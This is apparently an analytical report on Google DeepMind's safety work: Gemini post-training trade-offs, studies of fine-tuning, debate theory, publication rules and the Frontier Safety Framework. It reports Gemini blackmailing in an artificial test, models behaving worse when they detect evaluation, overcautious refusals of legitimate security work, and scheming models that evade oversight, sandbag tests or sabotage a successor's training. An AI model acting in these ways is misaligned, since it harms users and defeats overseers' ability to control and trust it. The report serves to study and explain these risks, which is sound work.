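Google had to change many parts of the system that runs Gemini to install the probes, and Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting the company to start early. Changing Gemini itself is usually even harder, as Shah explained in an interview recorded in December 2025 for the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Gemini's developers have to produce a single set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. With those weights, the model must follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, run quickly and cope with many languages. Shah thought there were probably about 100 such requirements, and changing the model to improve one has "random downstream knock-on effects" on others.

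If the developers train the model to refuse to help with hacking, for example, it might start refusing legitimate security engineers as well. Adding training examples to correct this might make its answers longer or its programming worse. Each correction requires retesting everything else the model does. So although the safety team has many ideas for improving Gemini, Shah said, the company can carry out only a few at a time. It can update filters outside the model much more easily, but filters can't fix every problem.

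Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic about safety rather than hostile to it. He believes that Google DeepMind does care but that everyone is busy, and that a proposal does best when it specifies exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else.

Shah's description shows how product pressure could shape safety research even if no one at Google opposes that research. If two ideas would make Gemini equally safe, Google will first use the one that disrupts the product less. Researchers who want their work to have an effect will learn to propose ideas like that, and may stop thinking about the others. Shah's account is more believable because he wasn't complaining about his employer, but he also didn't claim that product pressure had distorted his team's choices.

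Dragan, who is Shah's manager and an ally of the team, had by then become co-leader of Gemini's post-training, in which developers shape the model's behaviour. She can get a safety change considered, but she is also responsible for many of the other requirements.

### The studies of Gemini's training

During pretraining, Gemini learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and receives rewards for good ones. A safety researcher who can change only a few things needs to know which stage matters most.

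In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The team gave them supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's usual mixture of examples, with no further training, and compared them with the released models. The tests included moral dilemmas in which the model could misbehave, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat. The team also ran both sets of models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from AI Studio, Google's service for developers.

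The partly trained and finished models scored about the same. The researchers had expected reinforcement learning to matter more, and they concluded that fine-tuning was a promising place to intervene. They warned that this might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

The title credits fine-tuning alone, which is a slightly stronger claim than the experiment supports. Stopping before reinforcement learning shows that the later training added little to these scores, but it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining. Reinforcement learning may also have an indirect effect, because developers often take the example answers from an existing "teacher" model, which may have learned some of its habits through reinforcement learning.

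Deleting the fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted behavior often fails to remove that behavior from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* investigates why by studying three behaviors of Gemini after fine-tuning: expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly artificial test.

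The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model that doesn't show these habits, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, using the same prompts but answers from a different model each time. The model still blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when trained on Olmo's original answers. So these two habits came mainly from the answers the model had learned to imitate. Distress depended more on which prompts the researchers used than on which model had answered them.

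The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's eliminated the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts did not. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. It seems that if developers only delete the bad examples, the model generalizes from the remaining Gemini answers, whereas replacement answers teach it to do something else.

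These results are preliminary. Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it is too weak to notice the opportunity, and the researchers still don't know exactly which features of the remaining answers pass on a habit. But the results are useful in practice, because a company that had deleted every visible case of a fault might reasonably think it had fixed the problem.

The study also supports one of the team's reasons for working on current models. If developers train each Gemini partly on answers from another, an unwanted trait can pass from model to model, so removing it early benefits more than one product. In the same experiment, the researchers used one method to trace both doubting the year, which is mostly a nuisance for customers, and blackmail, which is the sort of behaviour alignment researchers fear. Shah and Farquhar say that Deep Alignment works to get its projects into production,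 but they don't name any change to a released Gemini model that came out of these studies.

### Debate, and other work without an early use

The team kept working on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, after getting results that could have justified dropping it. Its experiments before August 2024 found that weak judges who saw a debate did no better than those who didn't, on tasks where both the judge and the debaters had all the information. Two years later, debate still took up most of the effort in amplified oversight, which suggests that product needs had not taken over the whole agenda.

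Some of that work is pure theory. A long-standing objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into pieces that nobody can check. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick mathematical test that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime anyway, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but to identify a false one the honest debater would have to find a factor, which can be too hard for any computer. Under the older rules, the honest debater has to choose a range to challenge and will usually choose wrongly.

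*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with ever smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward proportional to the size of the error it spots in the probabilities, and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

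This makes the dishonest prover's trick fail, because the prover is as confused as the estimator. If one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it repeats the trick at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

The paper proves two results. First, an honest prover earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if it knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is "stable", meaning not too sensitive to errors in any of them. Here d is the number of levels, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Second, for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that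 needs only moderately more computation than the prover and keeps the prover's average reward below p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the prover's chance of being right and η is a small error. A prover can therefore do well only by answering the original question correctly.

Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is the least stable kind, and the method then takes as much work as checking everything. The method is also conservative, so a prover with a true but unstable argument may lose.

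The guarantees are far from a usable training method. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, and the error η must be even smaller to distinguish honest from dishonest provers. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which is then more than about 17 million. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level, and this factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. These are worst-case figures. Real systems might need far less computation, but nobody has shown this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments.

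An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem. Three authors from American universities found the error and corrected the definition of stability, and the revised paper is dated July 2026. Only two of the six authors work at Google DeepMind. Irving did his share of the work at the British government's AI institute after leaving the company. The laboratory continues to support this research, but the work depends heavily on people outside it.

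Shah and Farquhar list other projects of this kind. Some of their colleagues proved that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of its surroundings, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. Another group developed a training method that rewards an AI system only for its immediate step, with an overseer judging whether that step is a good idea for the long run. The system then has no incentive to prepare a cheat over several steps, even one that the overseer would never notice. In a study of people checking facts, showing them evidence found by an AI system helped a great deal, but also showing them the system's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much. Google might eventually use that finding in a product, but doesn't need it to launch the next Gemini.

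### Did product needs narrow the agenda?

The team probably dropped sparse autoencoders for scientific reasons rather than because of product pressure. The autoencoders performed worse than a simpler method in a test where the team had expected them to do better, and people without a Google product to defend were reporting similar failures. The team had also abandoned research for scientific reasons before. By August 2024, it had stopped investing in studies of how networks learn, including its work on grokking, because they had mostly not produced the safety benefits it had hoped for.

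It is less obvious why the team chose this replacement. The failure of one tool for understanding models did not require anyone to move to present-day safety work such as defending Gemini against hackers. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that researchers who think constantly about impact within ten years will make important discoveries, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have planned their work that way. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the related objection that if a method has to beat simple alternatives on a practical task to survive, research that improves understanding without improving the score will disappear.

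Both objections concern the search for measurable results, which commercial pressure encourages but did not start. The approach has spread well beyond Google, and Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers follow it. This is some evidence that the science favours the approach, but the researchers may not all have reached that view independently. Shah and Farquhar believe that their team's change of direction significantly influenced others, and Arb Research lists the team's manifesto among the approach's main publications.

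Shah's position in 2024 is more helpful to the team. He said then that testable work on current products should not dominate while models were "not that capable", and they are now much more capable. The change therefore follows from a condition he stated before the team had a new policy to defend. But he didn't say how capable models would have to be, so the condition could also have justified the change a year earlier or later.

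The weakest part of the case is the claim that current models resemble the dangerous ones. In the December 2025 interview, reprinted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah said that the success of alignment methods on current systems wasn't much evidence about the problems that first worried him. Those problems arise when AI systems reason in ways that people can't follow, and he thought no existing model did this yet. Seven months later he and Farquhar wrote that progress on current models had a good chance of carrying over to future ones. The statements are compatible because the later one concerns models that can speed up AI research, which may arrive well before systems too advanced for people to oversee. So the argument for working on Gemini covers only the next stage, and the team still needs research like debate for the stage after that.

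On the available evidence, the science explains why the team dropped some work better than it explains what the team chose to do next. Product needs probably influenced that choice, at least because Gemini's developers can accept only a limited number of changes. Long-term research continues, but nobody outside the company knows how much staff time it still gets.

Figures for staff time and computing power by project in 2024 and 2026 would partly settle whether product needs determine the team's research. So would a list of the proposals that managers rejected, with their reasons. The most revealing cases would be methods that seem valuable for future AI systems but make Gemini slower or more expensive. If the team still develops such methods, and Google sometimes accepts the slower speed or added expense, then product needs do not determine the team's research.

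Google could also test the scientific argument by applying the fixes that worked on one generation of Gemini to each later generation and publishing how many still worked as the models became more capable. If most kept working, that would support the team's reasons for changing course. If most stopped working and the team continued with the same approach, product needs would be the more likely explanation for the change.

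## What gets published

Outsiders know Google DeepMind's safety research mainly through its papers and blog posts. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. If the new rules hold back safety papers, other laboratories and governments will learn less about how to make AI safe, and the number of papers will be a poor measure of how much safety research Google is doing.

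### The rules reported in 2025

According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's competitive edge. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers had to get several approvals before publishing and that some papers had to wait six months. Nolan writes that this embargo applied to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

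According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers also stopped some papers altogether, including those that contained sensitive details of Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competing models. Papers about faults in other companies' models could also face difficulties, because Google DeepMind didn't want to seem hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* identifies the competitor as OpenAI.

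One of the blocked papers described a weakness in ChatGPT. *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the story on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, relays a response from DeepMind's side that it handles such findings through "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this normally means that researchers tell the affected company first and give it time to fix the fault. That practice delays publication but doesn't prevent it, so the response conflicts with the researcher's account that the paper was blocked, unless the researcher mistook a delay for a refusal.

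Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. ITdaily reported that the company also acknowledged the policy had changed, so it doesn't dispute that it tightened the rules. But the reported reasons and the claims about particular papers come from anonymous researchers. Other articles about the rules add little support, because they all repeat the same newspaper report.

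Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, which makes AI tools for scientists, told The Next Web that the change ended an era of openness. She doubted that Google would release a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She probably read the reported policy too broadly, since the embargo concerned commercially sensitive generative AI and AlphaFold doesn't help a rival build a chatbot.

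The timing of the reported rules and the apparent wish to protect Gemini suggest that the merger had an effect. ITdaily attributes the change to the merger and says that teams working on commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams. But no manager has publicly given Gemini's position as the reason, and DeepMind's researchers were already complaining about layers of approval in 2019. Competition from OpenAI might have made DeepMind more secretive about its methods even without the merger.

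The merger helps explain the reluctance to publish results that make Gemini look bad. A laboratory that only did research would lose little if a paper showed its model coming second, but a company selling that model could lose customers.

### Do the rules cover safety research?

Most current alignment research is about generative AI, and none of the accounts of the new rules mentions an exemption for safety. Safety researchers look for faults in AI models, so they are also especially likely to produce the kinds of results that reportedly caused trouble. The blocked paper on ChatGPT, for example, was security research.

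The best evidence comes from a named researcher, Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and joined Google Brain in 2018. In March 2025, a few weeks before the newspaper's report, he announced in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the previous several years, and he blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or the managers he dealt with every day. He wrote that the leadership did not share his beliefs that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should be free of public-relations language and lawyers' hedging.

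Carlini chose not to give examples, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers had good reasons in particular cases. The "several years" he described may also include time before the merger. And because he came from Brain, he was comparing the rules of 2025 with Brain's rules in 2018. DeepMind may always have been stricter. If so, the merger made it harder for him to publish security research by putting him under DeepMind's existing practices, not through product pressure from Gemini.

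He also warned that his publication list misled outsiders. He wrote that he had kept publishing only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say". His paper count would have made him look productive until the day he left. A junior colleague with less of a reputation might have dropped the same papers, and no one outside would have known they existed.

Carlini expected Anthropic to share safety findings as research and keep its work on training better models private as product work. He conceded that he had received assurances that other employees might not get. The distinction between safety research and product work is sensible but can be hard to apply. Training on human preferences was both, so the rule would not have settled whether to publish it.

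The AGI Safety and Alignment Team has not publicly complained about the rules, and it has published results unfavorable to Gemini, such as its studies of blackmail and of the probes' weaknesses. Shah and Farquhar also mention a paper showing that models may behave worse when they detect that they are being evaluated. The researchers noticed this while testing Gemini, which had treated an alignment test as a test of strategic skill.

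Shah and Farquhar say the team's published research also lets other AI companies keep their models' written reasoning readable for longer, and the team has released a second set of free interpretability tools for Google's open models. So Google does not block all research that embarrasses Gemini or helps a competitor. But researchers told the newspaper they could not publish comparisons that rank Gemini below a commercial rival, and the blackmail and probe studies make no such comparison. Readable reasoning makes a competitor's model easier to supervise, but it would not obviously help the competitor win Google's customers.

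### Two attempts to count the papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, surveys safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The researchers read the companies' websites and searched the main online archive of machine-learning papers for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies.

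They found 80 papers and put each into one category. The largest was better use of human feedback, with 31 papers, followed by interpretability with 19. Ten papers were about keeping models reliable when they receive strange or hostile inputs, and nine were about tests for dangerous properties. The other 11 covered subjects such as honesty, power-seeking and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or on controlling a model that may already be misaligned.

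The figures for DeepMind are less reliable than those totals suggest. Delaney and colleagues credited Anthropic with 12 interpretability papers, which leaves at most seven for DeepMind and OpenAI together. In a comment on a forum post about the study (Stein-Perlman 2024, *IAPS*), Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the study had missed about half of the laboratory's interpretability work. He listed three missing papers and two more that a broader definition would have included. Delaney replied that neither search had found them, and that adding them by hand would be inconsistent unless he did the same for the other companies.

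Conmy also pointed to blog posts by his team that he considered as good as some Anthropic updates in the study. Delaney had included Anthropic's because the company's website called them papers, so the result depended partly on how each company labelled its work. The zero for interacting AI systems is similarly misleading. DeepMind had a team studying games and groups of AI agents, and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for whether such agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues knew of this work, but it fell outside their search, for instance because a title lacked the right words or the first author worked elsewhere.

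A second study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covered far more papers. It searched OpenAlex, a free database of research, for work from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. It kept papers with an author at one of five companies or six American universities and added publications from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for a total of 9,439. A keyword search followed by a check with an OpenAI model identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

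The model then sorted the 1,178 papers into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, AI agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. This definition of safety is much broader than the think tank's. It could include a paper on racial bias in a hiring tool, which would not have qualified for the earlier study.

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this method, Google DeepMind produced the equivalent of 969 generative-AI papers, against 369 for Microsoft, 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. It also produced more safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities.

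But the 969 papers come from all of Google. Strauss and colleagues combined "Google" and "DeepMind" for all five years, so their total includes Google Brain before the merger and Google Research after it. This prevents an artificial jump at the merger but can't show what happened to DeepMind itself. Delaney and colleagues left Brain out until April 2023 and counted the merged laboratory from then on, so their count follows DeepMind but covers a different group of researchers after the merger.

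Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative-AI papers from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, more than at any other institution except perhaps Meta, for which their data were incomplete. They suggest that the laboratory was deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, and that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini. This fits the newspaper's account. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities don't have the same commercial reason to withhold papers, so part of the decline probably has another cause, such as a delay before new papers reach the database. These figures also cover all generative-AI papers, and the trend for safety papers may have been different.

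About 16% of the five companies' generative-AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and wrote little about harm from products already in use. On misinformation, for example, Strauss and colleagues count the equivalent of eight papers from the companies and 53 from the universities, although the universities wrote only a little over twice as many papers overall. They argue that companies have little reason to publicize harm done by their own products. The pattern is consistent with that explanation but can't show whether managers blocked such papers or researchers never proposed them.

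Errors in data like these can be large. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their records were missing one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. They had found 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's other work combined.

### How the measure changes the answer

Stein-Perlman said that the best available way to compare the value of companies' safety publications was to count them and perhaps ask friends for their impressions. Even a perfect count would not settle which measure to use. Suppose that in 2022 DeepMind and Google Brain each published 200 papers, with 20 of DeepMind's and eight of Google Brain's on safety. In 2024 the merged laboratory publishes 240, including 30 on safety. The table uses these invented figures.

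| Measure | DeepMind alone, 2022 | DeepMind and Brain, 2022 | Merged laboratory, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 200 | 400 | 240 |
| Safety papers | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 10% | 7% | 12.5% |
| Safety researchers | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Safety papers per safety researcher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety papers on the company's strongest models | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The merged laboratory published 7% more safety papers a year than DeepMind and Google Brain had together. It published 50% more than DeepMind had alone, but most of that increase comes from including Brain's authors, who were already writing eight safety papers a year before the merger.

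The share of papers about safety rises from 7% to 12.5%, mainly because the laboratory publishes far fewer papers about everything else. An embargo on generative-AI methods could have this effect, so the company could look more committed to safety just by becoming more secretive. Google DeepMind also publishes research on biology and other sciences, and more papers in those fields would lower the safety share even if the safety team's work didn't change.

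In the example, output per safety researcher falls by a quarter, possibly because reviewers are blocking papers, researchers are spending their time on Gemini's defences, or projects have become longer. Meanwhile, the number of safety papers on the company's strongest models triples. Someone who believed the diversion prediction could cite the first figure, and someone who believed the proximity prediction could cite the second, and both figures would be accurate.

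The same problem arises with the real safety team. Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 summary, which covers nearly two years, mentions about 30 papers, posts and reports that the team wrote or helped to write. If the team had 40 members throughout, the middle of Shah's 2024 range, it produced fewer than 0.4 per member a year. The team also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work over the same period, and including those raises the figure to about 1.25. There is no equivalent figure for the years before the merger, so neither number shows whether the team became more or less productive.

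A study's rules about authors determine how it counts outside work. Delaney and colleagues would have missed most papers whose first author was a student or an independent researcher, unless the company's website linked to them. Strauss and colleagues would have credited Google with a fraction of each paper, based on how many of its authors worked there. Neither rule measures how much the Google adviser contributed, which could range from an occasional conversation to the central idea.

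Advising outsiders may also let the team share ideas despite strict internal review, because an outside researcher working on open models doesn't need confidential information about Gemini. But only people inside Google can study questions that require access to Gemini's training data or internal activity, and Google decides whether they may publish that research.

### What the safety team leaves unpublished

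The team's experimental work on debate is the clearest example of work that a count of papers would miss. It takes up most of the team's effort on amplified oversight, but Shah and Farquhar write that it "has not been published yet". They link to a talk that explains the approach, and the team has published theoretical results. Someone who judged the team by its recent papers would conclude that debate was a small theoretical project, when several experimenters work on it. In this case the lack of papers makes Google's long-term safety research look weaker than it is.

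Shah and Farquhar don't say why they are holding the experiments back. The word "yet" suggests that they intend to publish. The work may be unfinished, or the results may be disappointing, as the team's earlier debate experiments partly were. If the experiments use Gemini's own training methods, the embargo could also apply. Shah has described an ordinary cause of delay in a related area, where a test of a model's dangerous abilities can be good enough for Google to use in its decisions long before it is robust enough to describe in a paper.

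The team also leaves unpublished most of its work on mitigations, the defences that stop people from using Gemini for serious harm. Secrecy helps here because an attacker who knew exactly how a filter worked could practise against a copy of it. Delaney and colleagues expected such research to be especially likely to stay private, and warned that a low count of published papers might make it seem more neglected than it is. The same caution applies to tests for chemical and biological weapons, since the questions and model answers may contain dangerous information.

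When a company keeps a defence secret, other companies can't copy it, and outside researchers can't find its weak points before criminals do. Kramár and colleagues published the design of Gemini's probes but not the exact classifier that Google runs, so other companies can still learn from the design.

Companies can also have commercial reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that many safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them may help competitors. They add that a company that has demonstrably studied how its product might be unsafe could more easily be found negligent if the product later causes harm. A lawyer might therefore advise against publishing evidence of risks that the public would want to know about.

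The form of a restriction suggests its purpose. A fixed six-month embargo does little to prevent misuse, because instructions that would help someone make a weapon are still dangerous after six months. It can give engineers time to repair a security flaw, but some flaws take longer to repair than others. Six months makes more sense as a way to protect a commercial lead, because rivals often discover the same method on their own before long. The risk of misuse also can't plausibly explain why Google would hold back a paper showing that Gemini scored worse than another company's model.

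Even a temporary delay can be serious for safety research. If a team finds that a common training method makes models deceptive, other companies may train several new models with that method during the six months before the paper comes out. Google could warn those companies privately, as it might with a fault in ChatGPT, but researchers at universities and smaller companies would probably not receive the warning.

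## Safety testing and the release of Gemini models

Google's main procedure for keeping dangerous AI models from the public is the Frontier Safety Framework, which it adopted in May 2024. Testers check whether a new model has abilities that could lead to severe harm, and managers are supposed to act on the results before release. Google has reported these tests more fully and promptly since a dispute in 2025, but no dangerous result is publicly known to have delayed a Gemini launch.

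### From a test to a decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with a severely harmful act, or carry one out itself. For cyberattacks, testers can give the model practice computers to break into and count its successes. Testers can't do this for biological weapons, so they ask the model about the difficult steps and experts judge whether the answers would help. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers should also try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power. Attackers would do the same, and a model tested without these resources could look safer than it is.

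Google compares the results with three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | Meaning | What Google is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capability level | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm | Assess the risk that remains after safeguards |
| Alert threshold | The model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment | Work out how close it is and draw up a response plan |
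| Critical capability level | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Assess the remaining risk and write a safety case |

A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the damage an attack would do multiplied by its chance of success. In a hypothetical attack that would kill 100,000 people, a model that raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 100 expected deaths per attempt. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its own estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

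Google uses two kinds of safeguard. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, which matters because a thief could remove any protection trained into them. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, banning abusive accounts and monitoring what users ask. The probes that the alignment researchers helped build are meant for this monitoring.

A safety case is an argument, which others can check, that safety measures have reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. Part of the argument was that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it could both evade oversight and understand its own situation as well as the most capable people. If both abilities are necessary, testers need to show only that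 the model lacks one. The argument fails if one ability is enough to do severe harm, or if the model deliberately did badly on the tests.

Before Google releases a model that has reached a tracked or critical level, what it calls the "appropriate governance function" has to find the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't identify this body, which is presumably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum or something above it. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but not who can stop a launch.

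### Cyberattack tests on Gemini 3 Pro

A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. No test measures that directly, so Google breaks it down into skills an attacker needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares AI companies' testing, lists four such skills: reconnaissance, making tools, using them, and operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

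Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in its original set. Google also tested the model on 13 challenges from a newer, more difficult set, and it completed none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, so it could release the model without a safety case for this risk. Three months later, it reached the same conclusion about the next model. Google wrote in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), in a passage reproduced by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, that it was continuing to deploy safeguards against this risk.

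The model had nearly mastered the skills by the first score but was still far from a complete attack by the second. Google had good reason to add the second set, because a test that a model almost passes can't measure how much further it has to go. But the verdict depended on tasks that Google had chosen and on its judgment of how a score of zero out of 13 relates to real-world harm. A model that can do most of an attack, but not all of it, may still be useful to a criminal who can do the rest.

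Under the framework, Google can also respond to an alert by raising the alert threshold if it thinks the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets Google make that judgment after a model has reached the threshold.

### Four versions of the framework

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, thirteen months after the merger. The framework covered autonomy (a model's ability to act without human help), biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

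In August 2024 the leaders of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team agreed with critics that this version contained no commitments. They said that the science was at an early stage and good practice would have to change, and wrote that they cared about "whether the work is actually done". They believed it had been done, because Google had run and reported tests on Gemini 1.5 that were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They were also proud of setting the standard for openness about such tests.

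This is fair evidence that a company can do more than it has promised. It is weaker evidence of what the company will do in the future, since a commitment is meant to hold even when the company would rather not keep it. In August 2024, testing and publication did not yet conflict with an important launch. In spring 2025, Google released its strongest model without publishing any safety results.

Google had already published version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarizes its additions on deceptive alignment, the danger that a model will conceal aims its developers don't share. Shah and Farquhar single out this version as substantially stronger. It clarified which safeguards Google expected at each level of danger, and they say it made Google the first company to include misalignment in a framework of this kind. Alignment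 research was thus directly informing company policy less than two years after the merger.

Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model would reach this level if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google also extended safety cases to some internal uses of its models. A model that can do advanced AI research might cause serious trouble before customers have access to it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

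Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, identifies two main changes. Google introduced the tracked levels, and it recommended stronger security for models that reach a critical level for misuse, to protect them better against insiders and well-funded criminals.

One of the tracked levels concerns misalignment. A model reaches it when it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without more safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then assess the danger periodically, including from high-risk uses inside the company, but doesn't need a safety case. Shah and Farquhar confirm that tracked levels have lighter governance obligations because they cover less severe risks.

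Google classes a loss of human control as less than severe, probably because it thinks a model could meet the "cannot rule out" standard long before it posed a real threat, and that an early, modest response is better than none. Its critical levels for this danger depend instead on how much a model contributes to AI research. A model reaches the first level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than in the past. Google can therefore confirm that a model has reached this level only after the acceleration has begun.

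### What Google can still decide for itself

By version 3.1, the framework had become a fairly detailed procedure, and much of it is worded as requirements. For example, Google will release a model that has reached a critical level for misuse only after reviewing a safety case. But the framework does not define "acceptable" risk numerically, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Google also says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Two careful managers could therefore both follow the framework and reach different decisions from the same results.

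When judging the risk of misuse, Google may take into account what competitors have released. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection, withholding Gemini would prevent little harm, because a criminal would use the other model. This reasoning is reasonable for any single release, but if every company applies it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Google partly recognizes this problem and says that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

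Google allows other exceptions. A small number of trusted testers may receive a model before the full assessment if the governance body accepts the risk. Google may release a model's weights publicly with less security than it recommends if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated danger to public safety, Google says only that it "aims" to inform governments.

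The framework also sets no deadline for publishing test results. Google could assess a model thoroughly before launch, publish nothing for months and still comply. Outsiders would then have no way to tell whether Google had followed its own procedure.

ConductAtlas argues that disclosing a cyber alert makes a model a concern under the European Union's AI Act, which has requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A regulator could therefore take an interest in a result that Google's own framework leaves to its managers.

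### The first reports, on Gemini 1.0 and 1.5

Google DeepMind began publishing these tests before it had the framework. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, came out on 20 March 2024, 105 days after Google launched the first Gemini models. The researchers tested Gemini 1.0's ability to persuade and deceive, hack, spread copies of itself, and reason about and change its own workings. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but saw early warning signs.

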